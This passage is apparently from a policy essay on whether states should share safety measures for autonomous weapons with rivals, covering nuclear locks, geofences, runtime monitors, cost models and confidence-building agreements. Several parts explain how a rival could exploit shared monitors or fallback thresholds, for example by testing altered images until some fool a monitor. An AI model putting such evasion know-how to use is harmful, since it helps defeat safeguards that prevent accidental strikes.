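A simpler explanation is that a government shares a safeguard when it expects the benefit, mainly a lower risk of accident or theft, to outweigh the harm from lost secrets and a stronger rival. This fits the record fairly well. Describing a coded switch in 1962 did almost no such harm. Helping Russia in 1994 was enormously beneficial because a stolen Russian warhead could have ended up anywhere. With China, the potential harm looked large, and there was no comparable fear that the state would fall apart.

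Pakistan is harder to explain this way, because many government experts considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But sharing safeguards also had serious drawbacks. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk.

Ding's explanation and this one overlap, because a lack of trust makes it riskier to share a complex device when the giver can't tell what the other side will do with what it learns. But they predict different timing. If danger drives the decision, help should come when the danger rises, whether or not the two sides' scientists know each other. If contact drives it, help should come only after the scientists have worked together for some years, even in an emergency. The Russian case can't distinguish between them, because danger and contact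 both grew rapidly in the same few years. Pakistan after September 2001 is a better test. The danger rose suddenly, contact remained poor, and the United States did not share its locks. This favours Ding's explanation, except that the law was also an obstacle to sharing.

The legal explanation is strong for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested one before 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so under the treaty it has no recognised arsenal to make safer. China tested in 1964, so the ban did not apply to it, and the refusal to help China must have had some other cause.

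Governments have also found ways round legal barriers when they wanted to. From the early 1970s American scientists secretly helped France improve its warheads through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described an approach and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This could convey a great deal, since in principle twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one design out of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The method also suited tacit knowledge, because an experienced designer can often recognise a bad idea without being able to write down a rule against it. With Pakistan, lawyers had concluded that even protective gear would be illegal, yet the administration supplied fences and helicopters. The law was evidently flexible enough to allow some help, though perhaps not the sharing of locks.

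The Clinton administration also had a political reason not to help Pakistan look after its weapons. In 1998 it still hoped to make Pakistan give them up, and helping would have signalled that it had accepted them. Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the objections were nonsense. He told the Times that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," including Iran.

### What four cases can prove

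Suppose four yes-or-no factors might matter: whether the safeguard is complex, whether the scientists have worked together before, whether the law forbids the transfer and whether the danger is urgent. These can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Four cases cover at most four combinations, which leaves at least twelve with no evidence, and either outcome is possible for each of those. So at least 2¹² = 4,096 rules would fit the record. Most are silly, but at least one besides Ding's is sensible.

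Ding's archives and interviews help because they can show what worried officials when they made their decisions. Evidence that officials refused a request because they didn't trust the people on the other side would support the theory more than the outcome alone does. But people interviewed decades later may give better reasons than they had at the time, and few of those who made the decisions of 1962 were still alive.

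Contact is also difficult to measure fairly. If even nine visits to China don't count as a history of technical cooperation, researchers have to specify how much contact is enough before they look at whether the sharing took place. Otherwise they can explain any refusal by saying the earlier contact was too limited.

The clearest comparison is within the Pakistani case, where the United States supplied fences but not locks during the same years. Low trust alone can't explain the difference, since it applied to both. The complexity of the locks might explain it, as might the law or the fact that a fence reveals nothing about American warheads.

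The United States was also the giver in all four cases, and it had rich laboratories whose scientists could travel, argue publicly and lobby their own government. A Chinese or Russian government with safeguards to offer might behave quite differently. The study shows that rivals can share weapon safeguards and makes it plausible that earlier contact helps with complex ones. It can't show how much contact is needed, or whether contact would have been enough to change the decision on China.

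### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The AI commission doubted in 2021 that AI has any equivalent of the nuclear locks that would reduce the risk of accidental escalation without greatly improving the weapon's military performance. A lock does not make a nuclear explosion more powerful, whereas a runtime monitor that recognises decoys prevents some accidents and also saves munitions for real targets.

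Software is also far easier to copy. A country that received a drawing of a built-in lock still needed a workshop, specialists and a warhead to fit it to, whereas one that receives the code for a monitor can run it the same day and pass it to a third country the next. The commission called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" for this reason. Tacit knowledge still matters, though. The code contains the threshold at which a munition breaks off its attack, but it doesn't explain how the testers chose that threshold or in what conditions they stopped trusting their results. The test results for the American mines used in Kuwait, for example, would have misled anyone who received them.

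The first coded switches lasted about 25 years, and the military had retired or replaced most of them by 1987. But drone software may change several times in one campaign, so a shared safeguard could be useless within months. Keeping it useful would take regular contact between specialists, which is easy to lose. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, and unofficial experts met at the centre in July 2026 to continue the dialogue.

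Nuclear and autonomous weapons differ most in how often they are used. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a lock that keeps a bomb inert does what its owner wants on almost every day. An autonomous munition may fly every night, and its owner loses a target when a fallback makes it break off an attack. A rival that supplied the fallback would also know what triggers it and could build a jammer to set it off. A commander with a borrowed fallback would therefore have much better reason to worry than Pakistan's generals, who feared a kill switch that may never have existed.

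## Does giving a rival safety methods make a state safer?

Helping a rival keep its weapons within limits makes a state safer only if the benefit of fewer accidents outweighs the harm from a rival force that may become better, larger or bolder. That depends partly on the method, but more on how the rival reacts, which is much harder to predict.

### A war that neither side wants

Suppose a rival's loitering munition loses its link during a naval standoff, mistakes a destroyer's radar for its target and kills twenty sailors. The destroyer's government has hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The rival's leaders call it an accident, but they would probably say that even if it were deliberate, and at first they may not know themselves.

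Human crews also make such mistakes, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge in their CNAS paper, but an autonomous system's mistakes are harder to interpret because outsiders can't tell whether anyone intended what the machine did. An incident can raise tensions without killing anyone. The paper notes that drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

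If one country's autonomous weapon malfunctions and the country it hits retaliates, both suffer. A state therefore has a selfish reason to want its rival's fallbacks to work. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the US National Security Commission on AI found little evidence that Russia or China tested autonomous weapons as rigorously as the United States, and noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. But Russia and China keep their procedures secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the procedures are weak.

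Sharing safety methods can make accidents rarer but each remaining one more dangerous. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival orders an attack on a ship and a 4 per cent chance that one of its machines attacks a ship by mistake. If a ship is hit, the chance that the attack was deliberate is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If shared methods cut the chance of a mistake to 0.8 per cent, that figure rises to 1 / 1.8, or 56 per cent. Attacks are much rarer overall, but the victim of one has better grounds for believing it was deliberate, and so for hitting back, even if it was a mistake.

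### Three ways to lose

One danger is that safety methods make the rival's weapons more effective, as a monitor that recognises decoys would. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief by Imbrie and Kania for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a difficult trade-off. Working together on safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but it may also let a competitor deploy military AI faster and use it better.

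Another is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure makes each act less dangerous. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can help a driver "drive faster and more dangerously". A rival with a better fallback might buy more munitions, launch them more often or send them closer to a border. If the self-destructing mines of the 1991 Gulf War had been more reliable, American commanders would have been less reluctant to use them and might have laid many more.

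The rival may also learn how to exploit the limits on the state's own systems. A state that explains how its monitor detects false satellite signals also reveals which ones the monitor would miss. If it explains when its patrol boats turn for home, the rival can make them turn back. The state can protect itself by sharing an old version or by changing its thresholds afterwards, but then it has to repeat its trials.

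### A formula for the trade-off

A simple formula brings most of this together. The yearly cost that a rival's autonomous force imposes on a state is

C = n(pA + qM),

where n is the number of systems, p is the chance that one of them causes a serious accident in a year, and A is what such an accident costs the state. The effectiveness of each system in combat is q, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the military cost of a perfectly effective system, allowing for the chance that no war happens.

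Suppose the rival has 100 systems, with p = 0.01, A = 50, q = 0.5 and M = 1. (These numbers are invented.) Then

C = 100 × (0.01 × 50 + 0.5 × 1) = 100 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 100.

If the state shares its methods, accidents become five times rarer, so p falls to 0.002, but the weapons also get better and q rises to 0.6. The harm to the state from each system is now 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, or 70 for a force of the same size. The benefit shrinks as the force grows and disappears at 100 / 0.7 ≈ 143 systems. Sharing therefore makes the state safer only if it causes the rival's force to grow by less than about 43 per cent.

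The limit is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost per system before sharing | Cost per system after sharing | Growth that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.0 | 0.7 | 43% |
| An accident costs 500, because it could start a major war | 5.5 | 1.6 | 244% |
| After sharing, an accident costs 100 instead of 50, because it looks deliberate | 1.0 | 0.8 | 25% |
| The rival uses each system four times as often | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
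| War is more likely, so M is 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5% |

Someone who thinks a single malfunction could start a war between nuclear powers will favour sharing even if the rival's force triples, but someone who expects to fight that force next year will see almost no benefit. They disagree mainly about A and M, neither of which can be measured. Too few accidents have led to wars to estimate A reliably, and estimating M requires guesses about a war that hasn't happened.

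The fourth row shows why counting weapons is not enough. If the accident chance is 0.0002 per mission, increasing each system's missions from ten to forty a year raises p from 0.002 to 0.008. That removes the whole benefit, even though the rival has bought no more weapons. Smaller increases in both weapons and missions can also remove it. With 20 per cent more systems, each flying about 23 missions a year, the state's loss from the rival's force is again about 100.

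The formula also leaves out what the rival learns about the state's weapons. If that exposure does 16 units of harm to the state in total, sharing leaves the state better off within a year only if the rival's force stays below (100 − 16) / 0.7 = 120 systems.

### How a rival might react

The rival's growth in this formula is a guess, but a formal model can derive the rival's reaction from each side's incentives. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, models two states racing to be the first to use a dangerous new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, it can wait or use a version of the technology that its knowledge allows.

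The most capable version a state can build is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A less capable version is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, while a disaster gives both states −1. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how badly each state wants to stop the other from winning.

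In an example with low enmity (e = 0.3), the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the leader uses its less capable version before the laggard acts, it has a 45 per cent chance of winning, a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Its most capable version has only a 5 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The paper varies the chance that this version causes a disaster, and the states change their behaviour when that chance passes about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. The last column below follows from the paper's rules and settings.

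| Disaster risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the safer version | About 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses its safer version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use their most capable version | About 10% |
| 16% | Both always use their most capable version | About 17% |
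| 5% | Both always use their most capable version | About 5% |

Cutting the risk of each use from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster, because both states stop holding back. Further cuts then reduce that chance, since the states are already taking as much risk as they can. But even at 5 per cent, the lowest risk this example allows, the overall chance of disaster is slightly higher than it was at 22 per cent. When several outcomes are stable, the paper uses the safest one, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that the states coordinate badly.

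Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful weapon safer, in the hope that states will choose it over a more dangerous one.

Surprisingly, a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the overall danger when enmity is high. Losing is then so bad that states use their most capable weapons even when these are very risky, so risk compensation is weaker. In this model, a state should worry more about emboldening a cautious rival than about helping a reckless enemy.

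Whether this applies to autonomous weapons depends on how much states are still holding back. In 2022, Stafford and colleagues wrote that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. Russia has since deployed the V2U, so that restraint has gone for some weapons, and better safety would probably help there. Fear of mistakes may still restrain a government that keeps an operator in charge of every strike. The model also assumes a race for one decisive prize, in which a disaster would be worse than losing. Most accidents with cheap drones are much smaller, and states can expand their fleets gradually, which the model doesn't allow for.

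The paper has another result that favours sharing. A laggard that badly wants to win, and whose inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working, may gamble on it before it is safe. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk. Helping it catch up could therefore reduce the danger, although this means sharing capability as well as safety. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating the result as a general policy, and suggest that reducing the enmity between the rivals may be more effective.

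### Refusing, attacking or helping

*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) models a related decision, in which the United States chooses how to respond to a country building nuclear weapons in defiance of the non-proliferation rules. Those rules deny the country critical materials, which makes its arsenal more likely to be unsafe. The United States can continue to condemn the programme, attack it, or give up on stopping it and help make it safe.

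In their models, the best choice depends on whether the United States takes a purist or a pragmatic view of proliferation, on the country's type, and on how close the country is to fully deploying a weapon. A country's type covers its size, its closeness to the United States and its tolerance for risk. The stages are having no weapon, having one but not yet deploying it, deployment, and full deployment.

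For a small enemy such as North Korea, Feaver and Niou used a signalling game, in which each side has to infer from the other's actions what type of opponent it faces. Each side tries to push the game towards the outcome it prefers. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, whatever its type, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy, whatever its type.

The stage of deployment matters for autonomous weapons too. Before a rival has fielded a munition, a working fallback may remove its generals' last objection to doing so. Once thousands are in service, the same fallback does less to encourage deployment and can prevent more accidents. But if a state makes it known that it helps everyone who has already deployed, a hesitant government has one less reason to hold back. A policy that makes sense for each rival separately can therefore still increase the number of countries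 with such weapons.

A drone fleet, unlike a completed nuclear programme, can keep growing for years, so a state could offer its safety methods in return for a limit on numbers. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a broader bargain, in which a technology leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous ones. Such a deal can enforce itself because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Paying the laggard works less well because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this. When the prize is large, the sharing bargain works only if the leader's lead is neither too small nor too large.

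In the worked example, a cap of 120 systems would keep the cost of the rival's force at or below 84, as long as p and q stayed the same. The cap would be hard to enforce, because a state can't take back a method it has already explained, so the rival could collect everything useful and then expand. Sharing in stages would help, because the state could withhold later methods if the rival broke the cap, provided that the rival valued those methods enough to comply until it received them.

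Sharing safety methods also reveals something about how advanced the giver is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may drastically cut safety to win when they discover they are close. In their model, openness is safer than secrecy except when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A state should therefore be most careful about sharing in fields where it is only slightly ahead and a slight lead could decide a war.

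### The Commission's test

The AI commission thought the United States might share with Russia and China features that stop unauthorised people from using a weapon or changing its key settings, with any cooperation decided case by case. In an endnote, it questioned whether AI has an equivalent of the nuclear locks and left the question open. That doubt can serve as a practical test, under which a method is suitable for sharing if it reduces unauthorised or accidental escalation without significantly improving the weapon's military performance. An access lock of this kind probably passes, because it adds little to the performance of a force whose own soldiers already have the codes.

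**Geofences.** A basic geofence passes the test easily because it doesn't help the weapon find or hit a target. Suppose it cuts p from 0.01 to 0.007 and leaves q at 0.5. The expected harm per system falls from 1 to 0.85, so sharing makes the state safer as long as the rival's force grows by less than 18 per cent. Much of the method is already public, including NASA's work on Safeguard. But a geofence also needs good navigation, which would help far more drones reach their targets under jamming. A state could share the boundary calculations and the rules for setting margins without sharing its best navigation.

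Self-deactivation, such as a battery that reliably runs down or a switch that disarms a drifting mine, prevents accidents after the weapon has stopped being useful. It passes the test because, if anything, it slightly reduces performance by shortening the time the weapon works. But it may increase use, as the reluctance of the American commanders in 1991 suggests. The test misses this risk compensation because it includes p and q but not n.

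A runtime monitor that checks fuel, time or sensor health improves a weapon's performance only a little. One that recognises decoys or unfamiliar targets improves it a lot, and an enemy who knows its threshold can work out what it will miss. Sharing such a monitor does not make a state safer if the rival can use it in combat. The state might still share published general mathematics, such as conformal prediction, and withhold the features, data and thresholds from its own weapons.

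**Test methods** are the hardest to judge, because a good trial shows where a weapon stops being reliable, and the rival can respond by either restricting the weapon or fixing it. To limit how much a rival can fix, Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only a general account of the testing process, without the technical information that would help most. RAND gives a similar example from civilian AI, in which a test of how well a model can hack could also help train it to hack. Similarly, decoy images for finding a classifier's mistakes are also good training material.

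Better tests can also reduce the size of a force. If a munition fails in snow during a trial, a cautious general might cancel half the order. More realistic tests before the Gulf War might have led American commanders to use fewer mines. Test methods are therefore unusual because they could make a force either larger or smaller. A rival that overestimates its weapons would probably become more careful, while one that already suspects their faults would learn how to fix them.

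The test is stricter than the formula. In the worked example, q rises by a fifth, which many officers would call significant, but sharing is still a net benefit if the rival's force stays the same size. A strict test is reasonable when A is a guess, because the harm from a more effective enemy is fairly certain, while the benefit of avoiding a war is speculative. But it could lead a state to withhold a method that would have prevented a catastrophe. The test is too lenient, however, about methods such as self-deactivation that barely improve a weapon but make commanders more willing to use it.

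### Would the rival manage without help?

Supporters of sharing sometimes argue that a capable rival will discover the methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true of China's AI researchers, but says even a few months' lead could matter.

The reply that the rival will soon catch up is also weaker than it looks, because catching up sooner reduces the benefits of sharing as well as the harms. If the rival would find the methods in two years, sharing them now brings two years of fewer accidents and more effective weapons. In the worked example, with no growth in the rival's force, the net gain is 30 a year, or 60 in total. If the rival would find the methods in six months, the gain is only 15. Exposure doesn't shrink in the same way, because the rival learns something about the giver's machines that it might never have discovered by itself. If that exposure is a loss of 16, sharing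 six months early leaves the giver slightly worse off. The argument that the rival will soon catch up therefore supports sharing only when the method reveals little about the giver.

Opponents of sharing reply that the rival already has good reasons to avoid accidents. Its munitions are expensive, and it does not want them to hit its own soldiers or start a war by mistake. That is true, but a rival mostly considers its own losses. Suppose an accident costs the rival 10 and its neighbour 50, and a monitor would cut one system's yearly chance of an accident by 0.008. The monitor is then worth 0.08 a year to the rival and 0.4 to the neighbour. If it costs 0.15 a year to run, the rival won't install it, although the two countries together would gain 0.33 a year.

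Competition can weaken these incentives further. Horowitz and Scharre describe how each side may cut testing because it expects the other to do the same, so that both field weapons they don't trust. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is already lowering the level of safety that people in the United States accept for military AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who observed that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the welfare of the regime and too little to the risk to individuals. If so, a rival may knowingly use unreliable weapons, and information about safety would change little. Imbrie and Kania leave open how much different countries care about reliability when they field weapons, although the value of sharing safety methods depends heavily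 on the answer.

The rival's incentives also create a problem for the Commission's test. A rival that is given a monitor's design avoids the cost of developing it but still pays 0.15 a year to run it. If the monitor only prevents accidents, it is worth 0.08 to the rival, which probably won't install it. If it also raises q by 0.1, as in the worked example, and the rival values that gain at 0.1, the monitor is worth 0.18 and the rival installs it. So the methods that are safest to share may be the ones a rival is least likely to use, unless they are very cheap, like a switch in a mine's firing circuit or a few lines of code that keep a boat on its own side of a line.

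## What can be shared, with whom and by what route?

A state can help a rival avoid accidents without handing over any device. For example, it can explain its approval procedures or warn the rival when one of its own drones stops responding. Sharing this information reveals little and mostly falls outside export controls. A weapon's settings and code reveal far more, so a state would normally share them only with close allies, if at all.

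### From a principle to working code

The items below run from least to most revealing. The order reflects only how much each item reveals, so the cost formula and the Commission's test above still apply to each one.

| What a state shares | What the receiver gains | What the sender exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The principle that every system needs limits | A reason to demand limits from its own engineers | Almost nothing |
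| Approval procedures | Questions to answer before fielding a weapon | Which risks the sender takes seriously |
| A signal that a system is out of control | Time to get out of the way, and a reason not to hit back | That the system has failed, and roughly where it is |
| Accident reports | Warning of faults that its own machines may have | A weakness, at least until engineers fix it |
| Test methods | A way to find where a weapon becomes unreliable | Conditions that the sender's trials leave out |
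| Actual parameters | Distances and places to avoid | How to trigger a fallback, or stay just short of triggering it |
| Code | A working monitor or fallback | The parameters, plus flaws that the sender hasn't found |

In his 1962 speech on nuclear locks, McNaughton shared little more than a principle. Approval procedures are almost as easy to share. The American directive on autonomous weapons is public, so any defence ministry can copy its review by three senior officials. But the text doesn't show how strict those officials are, and the Pentagon won't discuss individual reviews.

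The risk of sharing an accident report depends on how detailed it is and when it is shared. In one accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it. Any navy could benefit from the advice to fit an engine shutoff that software can't override. Knowing the exact fault that started the engine would mainly help someone who wanted to cause it again, and only until the boats had new software. A navy could therefore describe the accident and the remedy within days, and withhold the technical cause until it had fixed the fleet.

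Descriptions of test methods need similar editing. If a description mentions that the patrol boat's trials stopped at two-metre waves, an enemy learns to attack in three-metre waves. The sender can explain how it chooses test conditions without listing them.

Some parameters are useless unless outsiders know them. Fishing crews need to know how far to stay from the patrol boat in the earlier example, which turns away at a random distance between 300 and 700 metres. The navy can tell them to stay at least a kilometre away, which protects them without revealing the distances at which the boat turns.

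Sharing code exposes the most because a rival can attack it in private. With a copy of the monitor, the rival can test a million altered images on its own computers and keep any that get through. If one in 100,000 does, the rival has ten ways to fool the monitor before approaching a real boat. Simple code without secret settings is an exception. NASA described Safeguard's boundary checks openly, and knowing how to count the edges of a map area doesn't help anyone push a drone across the boundary.

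### Which technical work is safest?

Researchers have considered the same problem for AI in general. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge cooperation by four risks:

- It may advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology.
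- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the last two.

Verification here means checking a claim somebody has made, such as how much computing power a data centre contains. Checking a claim usually adds nothing to what the system can do, and the parties can agree in advance how much an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory using certified sensors of a set resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors pick up other secrets on site and that one side builds in a backdoor to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the verification tools in public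 and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols, meaning written procedures and agreed standards, mostly formalize what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. Governments can still bend standards to their own advantage. One promising subject for a protocol is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on which incidents to report, to whom and in what detail.

Infrastructure, such as shared computers, is riskier because a partner can use it for almost anything. Evaluations can teach a rival how to get more out of its own systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of prompting a language model to "think step by step". Testers used this prompt to measure a model's best performance, and developers then adopted it to improve performance.

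RAND, by contrast, suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical subjects altogether. Research into how AI models work internally aims to make them safer, but it has also inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. RAND prefers discussions of risk management, warning thresholds and incident reporting. It adds that the United States could learn from these too, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. But RAND concedes that non-technical advice can also encourage a rival to take more risk.

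Both positions favour protocols and incident reporting, but they differ on verification research. RAND's caution seems justified for weapons, because a data centre's owner may be willing to declare its computing power, while a munition's owner wants to keep the most important facts about it secret, such as when it breaks off an attack. The hash of a mission file described earlier avoids part of this problem, because investigators see the file only after an incident.

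### Rules for meeting at sea and in the air

Some agreements need no shared technology. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually short of a treaty, that states take to reduce the risk of unintended conflict. The classic example is the incidents-at-sea agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. It required crews to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and refrain from mock attacks, and the two sides met every year to review how it was working.

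Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, examined the agreement's record in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but didn't end them, and Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s.

*Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would need to fill gaps in existing agreements. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it, causing the loss of the drone. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A 2014 US-Chinese memorandum also appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It directs commanders not to shine lasers at people,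 but doesn't cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its link. Jamming can push a system out of its operating domain, so a promise not to jam in peacetime could prevent some exits.

A rule can't stop a state that intends to break it, and Shugart doubts that one would have saved the Reaper drone. But a rule may still limit the damage. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but probably fewer than if both sides had used guns.

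Markings and lights could show a passing captain that a boat has no crew, so there is no point in calling its bridge. Signalling how autonomous the boat is would be harder, because it may switch from remote control to acting alone as soon as its link drops. A marking also shows an enemy that sinking the boat would kill nobody.

States could close some areas to autonomous systems, but outsiders can't tell an autonomous boat from a remotely piloted one. A ban on all uncrewed boats, or only on armed ones, would be easier to check. Shugart proposes areas in which uncrewed systems would operate only unarmed. He doubts that China or the United States would accept permanent areas of this kind, but either could announce temporary ones when tension rises. The owner would have to set its geofences inside the announced line, with the margins for speed and position error described earlier.

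### Warning that a machine is out of control

Shugart also wants a way to announce that an uncrewed system has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer has effective control. Such a notice gives the crews of other ships time to move and can affect how they interpret an attack.

In the earlier example, a rival had a 1 per cent chance of ordering an attack on a ship and a 4 per cent chance of hitting one by mistake, so an attack had a 20 per cent chance of being deliberate. Suppose the rival manages to send a warning before 80 per cent of its mistaken attacks, and sends a false one before 20 per cent of its deliberate attacks. After a warning, the chance that an attack was deliberate is

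(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) ≈ 6 per cent.

Without a warning it is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 50 per cent.

The notice is reassuring, but once states expect one, its absence looks much worse, and the owner may fail to send one because it does not know that anything is wrong. The US Army thought its runaway Shadow had broken up near the launch site while the aircraft was flying to Colorado. If the rival sent a false warning before every deliberate attack, the figure after a warning would be 24 per cent, slightly worse than with no system of warnings.

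Sending a notice also puts the owner at risk of losing the machine, because it encourages others to shoot it down or capture it. That risk makes false warnings somewhat less attractive, but a state planning a deliberate attack might gladly accept it.

### What outsiders can check

Trust between the United States and China is low, so in his CNAS report Shugart recommends basing agreements on things each side can verify. He divides them roughly as follows.

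| Outsiders can check | Outsiders can't readily check |
|---|---|
| Whether some systems carry weapons, and which types | Whether a system is autonomous or remotely controlled |
| The position, speed and height of systems in view | How many systems are in an area altogether |
| Whether routine encounters follow agreed rules | When a system would use force in an emergency |
| Markings and lights | Which state owns it, or whether a company runs it |
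| Voice warnings and broadcast identification data | How its owner would react to losing it |
| | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |

Most of an operating domain is in the right-hand column or missing from the table. Foreign ships can see where the patrol boat goes and how it behaves near them, but not its position-error threshold or its fallback. Similarly, nobody can confirm even a sincere promise that armed systems will "shoot second" (return fire but never fire first) until someone shoots at one.

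The CNAS report departs from its own advice when it recommends a mutual promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines, because it lists this among the things outsiders can't readily verify. The stakes may justify the exception, but a government that suspected cheating would have no easy way to check.

According to the report, China tends to think inspections favour the stronger side and wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust. Observing ships from international waters avoids much of that dispute because it requires no inspectors.

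### A crisis played out on a table

CNAS tested Shugart's proposals in 2023 in a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through an imaginary crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes it from the viewpoint of a participant whose organisation helped fund the project. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands. The United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area. The players split into groups and considered how the crisis would unfold depending on which measures were already in force.

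They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them, or agrees and then breaks them, a position that Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* calls counterintuitive. Shugart told Breaking Defense that they would give up little by doing so, because American forces would probably program their machines to behave that way anyway. If each side's machines would otherwise cause half of the accidents, careful behaviour by one side could prevent up to half of them.

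Shugart also warned that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when governments might want to use uncrewed systems aggressively. Shooting down a drone lets a government show resolve without killing anyone, which Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A rule against interfering with drones would remove that option, so either side might drop the rule when tension was highest.

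The exercise is useful for finding weaknesses in draft rules, but it is poor evidence of how China would act. Founders Pledge lists American policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts among the participants, but mentions no Chinese officials. One-sided rules may also be easier to exploit than the players' conclusion suggests. If American boats always give way, for example, a rival can force them off course by sailing at them.

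### Export controls

Equipment is harder to share than rules because export laws rarely distinguish a weapon's safety devices from the rest of it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states that includes Russia but not China, keeps a list of items that members agree to control. The list has no general exemption for safety devices, and it puts the mechanisms that keep a warhead safe in the same entry as those that arm and fire it. It also covers remote-control equipment for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, which would probably include the receiver that picks up a safety officer's command to end a flight.

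American arms regulations control the information needed to design or build a weapon, and separately control helping foreigners to do so. They exempt general engineering principles and information already in the public domain, so an American engineer can usually teach the mathematics of geofence margins to anyone. But the engineer would need a licence to help a Chinese team fit a geofence to a munition, and American policy is to refuse such licences for China.

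Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers on civilian projects may also have to screen foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software.

These laws make sense for equipment that would improve a rival's weapons, but they can also block cheap devices that would mostly prevent accidents. A government can change its rules or grant an exception, though officials would have to publicly defend sending weapon parts to an adversary.

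### Allies, everyone or the rival

Allies are the easiest recipients. Giving an ally a better munition usually helps the sender, so M in the cost formula is zero or negative. Forces that fight together also need each other's actual parameters, as the loss of the Tornado showed. The danger is that secrets leak or the ally resells the equipment.

Publication reaches everybody, including small states that would never get a private briefing. A rival can take the advice discreetly, as Moscow could with McNaughton's speech, and its engineers can search open code for the kind of hidden switches Pakistan feared. But whoever publishes the material can't take it back, keep it from armed groups or ask for anything in return. Publication therefore suits principles, approval procedures and general mathematics.

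Direct sharing with a rival makes sense when the sender wants something in exchange, such as the rival's own accident reports, or when the information is urgent, such as a notice about a runaway munition that has to reach the right naval headquarters within minutes. Sharing anything complex directly also requires engineers to trust each other, as Ding found they did in the Russian case, and that trust takes years to develop.

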